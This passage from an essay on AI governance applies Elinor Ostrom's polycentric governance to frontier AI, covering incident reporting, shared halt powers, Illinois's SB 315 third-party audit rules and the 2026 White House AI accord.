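Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to prepare its defenses. Restricting the model for six months would still leave the hospital exposed for six months, as would halving its preparation time without a restriction. With both, the hospital would be ready when the restriction ended. In this example, temporary restrictions and resilience work best together. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well, but they oppose relying on restrictions indefinitely.

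The two sides are further apart on biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Critics answer that AI could also help governments, which screening would not stop because they have their own laboratories and don't need to order anything. Restricting public access to models probably wouldn't stop them either. Critics also reject the comparison with electricity, because a technology can spread gradually and still end up unlike anything before it.

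### What Elinor Ostrom found

Having several regulators, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, is a form of polycentric governance. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea to the study of cities in 1961, when reformers wanted to merge the overlapping local governments around large American cities. The three scholars argued that independent governments could work as a system if they took account of one another through competition, contracts and ways of settling disputes.

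The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this on police forces in the 1970s. They found that small and medium-sized forces generally served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones. But the best number of organisations depended on the task, and it made sense for a few larger ones to run services such as crime laboratories for many forces at once.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how people manage shared resources without a central authority or private ownership. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was hard because the fisherman whose turn it was would find his spot occupied.

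She found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource and rules that the users had helped to write. The monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. People could settle disputes cheaply, and the national government let them run their own affairs. Large systems also had several layers of organisation, with larger units handling what smaller ones couldn't.

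Some communities failed to manage the resources they shared. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, the authorities didn't enforce a limit on the number of nets, and fishermen kept adding more until there was little profit left for anybody. When Ostrom applied polycentric governance to climate change in 2009, she warned that polluters could move to places with weaker rules, that different governments' policies could conflict, and that unqualified people might certify emission cuts.

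AI meets many of her conditions poorly. Labs can't see each other's training runs the way fishermen can see each other's boats. An AI disaster would mostly harm outsiders, whereas overfishing mostly harms the village that does it. Penalties that start small are no use if the first offence is a catastrophe. Polycentric governance therefore suits tasks where people can see mistakes and recover from them, so world A still needs tighter control.

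### Dividing control of AI by task

Few institutions should hold dangerous pathogens or the weights of models that could guide an amateur through making a weapon, because a single careless holder could cause a disaster. Restrictions on physical materials are likely to last longer than restrictions on weights, since other developers tend to catch up within months. A restriction on weights could therefore expire once defenders are ready, unless the government can show that the model is still too dangerous to release.

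Incident reports are more useful when somebody sees all of them. If four labs each report a similar problem to a different regulator, nobody may notice the pattern. A shared database would solve this, and keeping copies at several agencies would prevent any one of them from hiding an embarrassing report.

American states are setting up separate reporting systems. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. These systems may also miss important incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical incident in Illinois only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a dangerous model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that part of the definition. Sagan learned a great deal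 from nuclear near misses, and a database that leaves out near misses would lose that kind of evidence.

Safety research is the easiest task to spread widely. Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning suggests that one funder's approval is enough for most projects, except experiments that create dangerous capabilities. Researchers also need access to advanced models, which a government could arrange under supervision without publishing the weights.

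Evaluation needs several groups with different methods, as well as a common set of minimum tests. A group that makes a serious finding should share it with the others.

Many companies can deploy AI for ordinary purposes, because a bad product usually harms a limited number of people and customers can switch. But developers should release the most capable models in stages, starting with defenders and a small group of users.

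The power to halt a dangerous project is harder to assign. Suppose three bodies each independently recognise 70% of dangerous training runs and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can order a halt, they stop 97% of the dangerous runs and 27% of the safe ones. If two have to agree, they stop 78% of the dangerous runs and 3% of the safe ones.

One solution is to let any of the three bodies order a short pause but require a second body's agreement to extend it. Delaying a safe project by a few weeks usually does little harm, and the pause gives the other bodies time to look at the evidence. This works only if they can examine the model themselves and the developer can't move its work elsewhere.

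### Outside audits in Illinois and at the White House

Two recent American schemes put part of this into practice by using outside auditors. Illinois was the first state to require them, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audits don't begin until January 1, 2028.

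The audits will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state. A developer that doesn't have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even $3 million would be less than 0.6% of any covered company's annual revenue.

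Morrison Foerster adds that auditors must have demonstrated competence in the safety of advanced models. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. These are better protections than NASA's safety offices had.

However, the developer still hires the auditor. Suppose there are ten auditors and each independently has a 10% chance of being too lenient. The chance that at least one is too lenient is then 65%, and a developer that wants an easy audit can look for that one. If the state assigned an auditor at random, the developer would have only a 10% chance of getting a lenient one. Adding auditors can therefore weaken oversight if developers get to choose among them.

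An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that audits are less reliable when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Checking an AI model is much harder than measuring factory pollution, but Illinois could assign and pay auditors in the same way.

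Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative who defends the law, complains in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that companies both write their safety plans and decide whether those plans are good enough. The audits solve only part of that problem, because an auditor can find that a company broke its own rules without being able to say that the rules were wrong.

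Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association worries that people will treat an audit as a "security blanket" and assume the auditor examined more than it did. Her industry has an interest in avoiding audits, but the concern is reasonable. An annual audit can also miss a model that a company trains and releases between visits, though Amodei's embedded evaluators might catch it.

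The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are less varied than they might seem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three use the same core template. Common definitions save companies money, but if the template omits a danger, all three states may overlook it. Illinois's audits depart from the template, which is useful because other states can see whether the audits work before copying them.

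The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is weaker because companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly and develop standards together, which leaves much of the epistemic power with them.

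Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, ask it to check only a few of them, and still say it had met the commitment. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but Illinois's rules on conflicts of interest show that lawmakers can write at least some of the missing requirements.

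CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met with government officials on December 3 and agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist.

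The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would stop states from creating new requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could prevent other states from following Illinois. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed letting states go beyond a federal minimum.

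According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her new version of the bill would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to stop the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

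A federal minimum would fit Ostrom's idea of several layers of government, since it would raise standards in the weakest states and let the others experiment. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one, and that won't always be obvious. For example, a state might require incident reports within three days, while the federal government allows two weeks but requires reports of many more kinds of incident.
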